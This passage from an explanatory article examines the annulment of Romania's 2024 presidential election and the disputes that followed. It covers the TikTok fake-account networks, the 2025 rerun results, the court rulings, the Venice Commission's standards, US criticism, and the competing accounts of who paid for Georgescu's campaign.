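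Several state agencies reported suspicious content to the platforms outside the Bureau's procedure. The interior ministry alone flagged 5,250 posts for alleged coordinated fake activity, breaches of electoral law or incitement to violence. By the day of the runoff, TikTok had acted on only about 27% of the agencies' requests and Meta on 60%. But TikTok quickly removed many of the posts named in the Bureau's orders, probably because only those orders carried the threat of a fine based on turnover. The procedure therefore worked fastest against unlabelled posts, including those that real people published under their own names. It did much less against the hidden networks that had prompted the ordinance, whose operators could ignore the labelling requirement and repost deleted material in edited form.

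### The case against TikTok

The European Commission had opened its own investigation of TikTok in December 2024, under the Digital Services Act, to determine whether the company had properly assessed and reduced the risks its service posed to the election. *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first investigation of election interference since the law took effect. The Commission had reached no decision when Romanians voted again in May.

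After the investigation opened, TikTok reported that it had removed a network of 27,217 fake accounts. It said the network had tried to promote AUR and, "to a smaller extent", Georgescu. This makes it less clear that a covert operation was built around Georgescu alone, although the report covers only the accounts TikTok found and chose to disclose.

Outsiders could do little to check such statements. Goanta and colleagues point out that journalists studying the 2024 campaign could only collect TikTok's data from outside or buy tools that did so, and that the intelligence agencies never made clear how they had investigated the platform. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request internal data, but they must specify what they want without knowing what the company holds. ODIHR adds that platforms have to report on their compliance only once a year, too seldom to be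 of much use during a month-long campaign.

The EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025 (Lawyers Week's *Romania's extra mile in the context of the upcoming Romanian presidential elections*). Its definitions, including that of a political actor, already applied during the rerun, but the duty to label posts came from the Romanian ordinance. Because the full regulation now applies, the question that the Romanian courts declined to refer to the Court of Justice matters across the EU.

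### How Dan overtook Simion

Eleven candidates stood on 4 May. The Bureau had rejected 13 of the 25 applicants, all on technical grounds except Georgescu and Șoșoacă. ODIHR concluded that excluding those two under criteria taken from court rulings, rather than explicit law, left room for arbitrary decisions and made the contest less inclusive. It still found that voters had a genuine choice and that the authorities ran the election efficiently.

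Simion, whose party had backed Georgescu, ran in his place and won almost 41% in the first round. Georgescu and Simion together had taken 36.8% in November 2024, so excluding Georgescu did not reduce the nationalist vote. Dan reached the runoff with 86,837 more votes than Antonescu, the joint candidate of the Social Democrats (PSD), the Liberals (PNL) and the Hungarian minority's party (UDMR). Ciolacu resigned as prime minister the day after the first round.

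| Candidate | 4 May | 18 May |
|---|---|---|
| George Simion (AUR) | 3,862,761 (40.96%) | 5,339,053 (46.40%) |
| Nicușor Dan (independent) | 1,979,767 (20.99%) | 6,168,642 (53.60%) |
| Crin Antonescu (governing coalition) | 1,892,930 (20.07%) | – |
| Victor Ponta (independent, former prime minister) | 1,230,163 (13.04%) | – |
| Elena Lasconi (USR) | 252,721 (2.68%) | – |
| Turnout | 53.21% | 64.72% |

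Dan started the runoff almost 1.9 million votes behind. The Liberals, the Hungarian party and the USR endorsed him, as did Lasconi and another eliminated candidate, Daniel Funeriu. Many of those who endorsed him cited a rise in extremism, according to ODIHR. Their support could not have been enough if the same people had voted in both rounds. Dan would have needed about 2.74 million of the 3.59 million votes that had gone to eliminated candidates, and Antonescu, Lasconi and Funeriu had won only about 2.2 million between them.

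Dan therefore also needed Ponta's voters, or people who had not voted on 4 May. About 2.1 million more people voted in the runoff than in the first round. If both finalists kept all their first-round supporters, Dan won about 74% of the remaining votes. The totals do not show how many of these came from new voters and how many from Ponta's, but the endorsements and the higher turnout worked in Dan's favour. A poll taken three to five days before the runoff had put the two men less than a percentage point apart.

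Television may have helped Dan too. In the runoff, the news channel Digi24 gave Simion 59% of its campaign coverage, most of it negative, while Antena 3 CNN treated Dan neutrally or positively. But Realitatea Plus favoured Simion and portrayed Dan mostly negatively. ODIHR thought the partisan coverage and the lack of a direct debate during the official runoff campaign had made it harder for voters to make an informed choice.

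On 30 April the Bureau found that Simion's campaign had sent more than a million personalised letters to pensioners, using their data from the voter register without their consent. It ordered AUR to stop the mailing.

### Two requests to annul the rerun

Sebastian Popescu, who had won 25,994 votes, asked the Constitutional Court to annul the first round. He alleged that coordinated comments and fake accounts on TikTok had artificially boosted the two finalists' popularity, and that the promotion of five candidates had proportionally reduced the exposure of the rest. The judges had made much the same argument about Georgescu's campaign when they annulled the 2024 election.

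This time the judges unanimously rejected the request, in *Hotărârea nr.38 din 9 mai 2025* (2025), or Ruling 38. The election law allows the Court to annul a first round only for fraud that could change which candidates reach the runoff, and whoever requests annulment must supply evidence. The judges held that Popescu had offered only personal opinions about TikTok and no proof of a related claim that dead people were on the voter lists. They ruled that complaints about unequal media coverage had come too late, because candidates must raise them during the campaign, and that alleged censorship by the Bureau was a matter for the Court of Appeal. Judge Elena-Simina Tănăsescu agreed with the outcome but thought the request inadmissible, since most of its points were late or belonged before another authority.

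The judges contrasted Popescu's lack of proof with Ruling 32, which had drawn on declassified intelligence notes. The distinction is fair, but it leaves candidates with little chance of proving this kind of manipulation, because they must file within three days of the vote and the platforms and intelligence services hold the evidence. The judges also held Popescu to the election law's test of fraud, whereas in December they had acted on their own initiative and relied on their general duty to oversee the election.

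Simion declared himself the winner on the night of 18 May, then conceded and congratulated Dan. Two days later he asked the Court to annul the election, alleging foreign interference and a campaign of false claims that he was extremist, anti-democratic and anti-EU. *Cerere de anulare a alegerilor* (Simion, 2025) describes many irregularities with a "convergent effect" of disregard for democratic principles, wording taken almost directly from Ruling 32. He filed the request under the same article of the election law as Popescu, so he too had to supply evidence. Calling an opponent an extremist is a normal part of campaigning, and even an unfair accusation falls far short of electoral fraud.

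On 22 May the judges unanimously dismissed Simion's request as unfounded and confirmed Dan's election. They closed the session to the public without giving a reason. Dan took office four days later.

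## Who criticised the annulment, and how was it defended?

The annulment was already a dispute between Washington and Europe three months before Dan's victory. US Vice President JD Vance attacked it at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to Marica (2025), in *US vice president says Romania canceled presidential election over “flimsy intelligence suspicions”*, this was the Trump administration's first official comment on it.

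### Vance in Munich

Vance told the Munich Security Conference that he worried less about Russia or China than about Europe's retreat from its own values (speech reprinted in Franke, 2025, *Munich Security Conference 2025 Speech by JD Vance and Selected Reactions*). He said Romania had cancelled an election because of "the flimsy suspicions of an intelligence agency" and "enormous pressure from its continental neighbors". He thought it fair to condemn Russia for buying social media advertisements, but argued that if a few hundred thousand dollars of foreign advertising could destroy a democracy, it had been weak already.

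Vance gave no details of the intelligence he called flimsy. He took Romania's argument to be that Russian disinformation had infected the election, and he did not mention the unlabelled posts or undeclared money the judges had relied on. The EU had encouraged this reading. Fortune (2024) reported that when the European Commission opened its TikTok case in December 2024, the EU spoke of protecting democracies from "any kind of foreign interference".

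Vance offered even less support for the claim of outside pressure. The closest he came in the speech was to cite a television appearance by a former European commissioner, whom Marica identifies as Thierry Breton. Vance said the commissioner had sounded delighted about the annulment and had warned that the same could happen in Germany. Breton had left office months earlier and was speaking after the ruling, so his remarks are not evidence that anyone had pressured the judges.

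Interim president Ilie Bolojan wrote that Romania's foreign policy would pursue stability, prosperity and security. Prime Minister Ciolacu promised free and fair elections and said that Romania defended the values Europe shares with the United States. Neither defended the evidence for the annulment or denied the alleged pressure.

Boris Pistorius, Germany's defence minister, shouted "That is unacceptable" from the second row and rewrote the speech he was to give two hours later. In it he replied that a democracy must be able to defend itself against extremists. He did not mention Romania. His examples came from Germany, where the far-right AfD could campaign like any other party and its leading candidate had just appeared on prime-time television. These examples would have made an awkward defence of Romania, where the authorities barred the candidate leading the polls a month later.

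Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, came closer to answering Vance's point about strong democracies. He agreed with his interviewer that interference works best where people already have grievances, and said that voters remain vulnerable to misinformation until governments deal with the cost of living. That concedes part of Vance's case. However, even a healthy democracy can need rules on who pays for campaigns, and those rules have little effect if no court can act on a serious breach.

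### The House report

On 3 February 2026, the US House Judiciary Committee published *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II*, a staff report drawing on documents obtained after the committee subpoenaed ten technology companies. The staff accuse the European Commission of using the Digital Services Act to suppress conservative and populist speech, and say that it took its "most aggressive censorship steps" during Romania's 2024 election.

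The critics' best evidence is TikTok's submission to the Commission on 7 December 2024, the day after the annulment. In it, TikTok said it had neither found nor received evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts associated with Georgescu's campaign. The existence of that network was a central allegation in the intelligence notes.

The documents also show that Romanian officials made some very broad demands. Before the first round, they asked TikTok to remove material because it was "disrespectful" and insulted the governing Social Democrats. Afterwards, they told the company to take down everything containing images of Georgescu. TikTok refused to remove private citizens' posts supporting him.

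The case against the Commission is weaker. In December 2024, TikTok told the Commission that it would restrict content with the words "coup" and "war" for 60 days. The staff present this as the result of pressure, but in the requests they quote, the Commission asked about TikTok's procedures and did not ask for a ban on those words.

The Commission dismissed the allegations as "pure nonsense" (Nuttall 2026, *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*). President Dan said that Romania was not the focus of the report (Spotmedia, *Romania Not the Focus of US Judiciary Committee Report*). Veridica's *FAKE NEWS* objected that the report was a political statement, not the official position of the United States. Veridica is right about the report's status, but none of these replies addresses what TikTok wrote.

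### When may a court cancel an election?

On 13 December 2024 Theodoros Rousopoulos, president of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, asked the Venice Commission when a constitutional court may invalidate an election. The Commission replied on 27 January 2025 in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). It set out general standards with which Ruling 32 can be compared, but declined to examine the facts of the Romanian case or the ruling itself.

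Cancelling an election must be a last resort, and only for irregularities serious enough that they may have changed the outcome. The Commission thought it too demanding to require proof that they did, but the irregularities must raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. A court that acts on its own initiative, as Romania's did, must explain what evidence convinced it.

Georgescu's sudden rise makes it plausible that the online promotion mattered. The judges asserted in Ruling 32 that the irregularities had distorted the vote, but they did not try to show how many votes the promotion might have moved, or whether Georgescu would have missed the runoff without it.

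The Commission also wanted any power to annul an election without a complaint to be exceptional and clearly regulated. The Romanian judges relied on their general duty to oversee the election, and the Commission pointed out that they had not mentioned the election law's detailed article on annulment.

Ruling 32 is weakest on fairness, because Georgescu had no opportunity to submit evidence and arguments before the judges cancelled the runoff. The Commission said that candidates who stand to lose from an annulment must have that opportunity, even when the court has started the case itself.

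It is less clear whether the ruling met the Commission's standard on secret evidence. The Commission said a court must not rely solely on classified intelligence, because the public could not verify its decision. Iohannis had declassified the notes before the ruling, so the judges arguably complied, but outsiders could verify little without knowing the agencies' methods.

Other parts of the Commission's report help the annulment's defenders. It accepted that breaches of campaign-finance and transparency rules online can justify cancelling an election, and that influence from abroad can do as much damage as a candidate's own misconduct. But it added that doing well on social media is not an offence, and that a court has to find that somebody broke a rule.

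The human-rights group APADOR-CH went further than the Commission. The full title of its *Venice Commission* claims that the annulment "violated several democratic standards". That is the group's own conclusion, though it is hard to dispute as far as the lack of a hearing is concerned.

The Commission also cited a 2009 survey which found that, in most of the countries it covered, a candidate whose violations led to an annulment could stand again. By that measure, Romania's exclusion of Georgescu in March was unusual.

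### Why Strasbourg did not decide

Georgescu applied to the European Court of Human Rights ten days after the annulment. In *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), application no. 37327/24, three judges unanimously declared his case inadmissible on 11 February and published the decision on 6 March. They did not rule on whether the annulment was right, because the case fell outside what the court could examine or lacked the necessary arguments.

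Georgescu's main complaint was that Ruling 32 rested on unsubstantiated accusations and violated his right to free elections. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees that right only for "the choice of the legislature". The judges concluded that Romania's presidency falls outside this guarantee because the president has too little power over legislation to count as part of the legislature. The president cannot introduce bills and can send a bill back to parliament only once, after which parliament can pass the same text again.

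He also complained that he had been unable to answer the accusations. The judges held that the Convention's right to a fair trial did not apply, because it covers civil rights and criminal charges, while standing for president is a political right and Ruling 32 had not decided a criminal charge. His complaint about the lack of a remedy failed for the same reason. He also invoked freedom of expression and association, but his lawyer supplied no facts or legal arguments in support.

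The Venice Commission regards a hearing as essential when a court annuls an election, but the European Court of Human Rights cannot enforce this under the right to a fair trial when the dispute is about the right to stand for president.

### Who paid?

Georgescu declared that his campaign had cost nothing, but there is reasonable evidence that somebody paid to promote him. On 28 November 2024, four days after the first round, TikTok told Romania's media regulator about "suspicious activity around potentially undisclosed paid political promotion videos" related to him. The company did not connect the videos with Russia. This account comes from the House report, which was written to discredit the annulment.

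They also cite an April 2025 BBC article reporting that Romania's tax authority had traced payment for the allegedly Russian campaign to the National Liberal Party (PNL). If the tax authority is right, this weakens the theory that Moscow paid for the campaign and makes it more likely that Georgescu benefited from spending missing from his accounts, which is much closer to what the judges had found.

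The Liberals' money does not show that Georgescu broke the law. The party had its own candidate, so it may not have meant to help him, and he may not have known about the money. Under the Venice Commission's approach, a judge should ask whether the third-party support a candidate received broke campaign rules. No Romanian criminal court has yet examined that question.

### How many accounts?

In its submissions of 7 and 13 December 2024, TikTok described a far smaller operation than the intelligence notes did. The company had found three covert networks during the election period, none run from Russia. The only one that promoted Georgescu operated from Romania and had fewer than 2,000 followers. It was probably the 78-account network described in IntelliNews' *TikTok reports intense fraudulent activity related to elections in Romania*.

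The House staff stop there, but TikTok later reported the network of 27,217 accounts that had mainly promoted AUR and, to a lesser degree, Georgescu. The investigative outlet VSquare reports that this network had 70,800 followers and operated through a provider of fake engagement. TikTok (2024) also listed a network of 4,453 accounts run from Turkey, with 8,841 followers, that again mostly supported AUR. The claim that only one network promoted Georgescu is therefore incomplete. Neither of these larger networks clearly matches the one in the intelligence notes, because both mainly supported a different political camp.

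These follower counts are small compared with Georgescu's 2.1 million votes. They may understate the effect, since fake accounts can push a video up TikTok's rankings without having any followers. TikTok also had an interest in finding little manipulation, because the Commission was already questioning it about its handling of the election.

Researchers outside the company and the government found a different kind of coordination. In *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024), the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online manipulation, reported that a network of Telegram channels had helped Georgescu reach 1.4 billion views on TikTok. This is good evidence that his rise was organised. But real supporters can organise on Telegram too, and the judges objected to hidden advertising.

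### Was Russia involved?

Moscow denies interfering, and the public case against it rests largely on statements by Romanian officials. Gabriel Elefteriu, deputy director of the Council on Geostrategy, a think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the declassified notes contained "no concrete evidence of Russian interference" and showed no credible links between Georgescu and Russia.

Florența's later allegations about trips to Moscow by Georgescu's associate Potra are more specific. If true, they would be evidence that Potra had contacts with Russia, but they would not establish who ran or paid for the TikTok campaign.

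Some fake accounts certainly pushed pro-Russian material in Romania. DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova’s Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* (2025) describes a network of fake and apparently hijacked accounts on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that amplified claims favourable to Georgescu after the annulment and later supported Simion. The activity DFRLab describes came after the ruling, so it cannot help to justify the annulment, and pro-Russian content does not by itself prove that Russia controlled the accounts.

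### AUR's report and Dan's answer

In July 2026 prosecutors opened a file on the annulment after receiving 600 complaints. AUR published its own version of events in a 432-page report on 23 November (Coșlea, 2026, *Replica lui Nicușor Dan la raportul AUR privind anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). Gheorghe Piperea, an AUR MEP, called the sequence of events "absolutely hallucinatory" when the party presented the report (Ionescu, 2026, *AUR prezintă un raport cu „trei lucruri extrem de grave”*).

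According to Cristescu (2026), in *Raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor*, AUR argues that the accusation of Russian interference served several interests as a "common language". It blames the USR for spreading the accusation, points out that neither Georgescu nor Lasconi represented the governing parties, and sees a "geopolitical interest" at European level. These possible motives do not show that anyone influenced the judges. The USR is also an odd suspect, since the annulment took away its candidate's place in the runoff. AUR has a stake in the dispute too, because the largest fake network TikTok disclosed had promoted AUR, although TikTok did not say that the party was behind it.

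On 27 November Dan conceded part of the argument. He said in Brussels that the election was annulled because of opaque funding and promotion of the campaign and abusive use of social networks, not because of Russian influence (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*).

The remark caused enough trouble that Dan issued a clarification the same day, which Cistelican (2026) quotes at length in *Nicușor Dan revine și clarifică declarația privind rolul Rusiei la anularea alegerilor*. Dan said he had been speaking "strictly" about the law. He maintained that Russia had tried to manipulate the vote as part of a hybrid war against European democracies, and said the prosecutor general's 2025 report proved Russia's influence.

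Dan's legal point is correct, since Ruling 32 rests on how the campaign was promoted and funded and does not name Russia. But he paraphrased the ruling loosely when he said that one of the Court's three grounds was the opaque use of digital technologies by a "state or non-state" operator. The judges attributed that use to a candidate, and mentioned state and non-state entities only in a general statement about free elections.

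The Venice Commission had noted the same omission in January 2025. It thought the judges still appeared to have identified an attack on Romania's sovereignty, because they referred to sovereignty and used information from agencies including the foreign intelligence service. The judges may therefore have had Russia in mind, but they did not give it as a reason, and a defence of the ruling has to rest on the reasons they gave.

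Popescu (2026) recalled in *VIDEO Nicușor Dan* that Dan had promised his own report a year and a half earlier. In September 2026 he was still not ready to publish it (Ionescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan spune de ce nu a publicat încă raportul*), and in November AUR claimed that it did not exist. On 3 December Dan said that it would detail Georgescu's connections with Russia (Ionescu and Dinu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*), but it had still not appeared. Even if it proves those connections, the report will support the judges' grounds for annulling the election only if it also shows who paid for the 2024 campaign.
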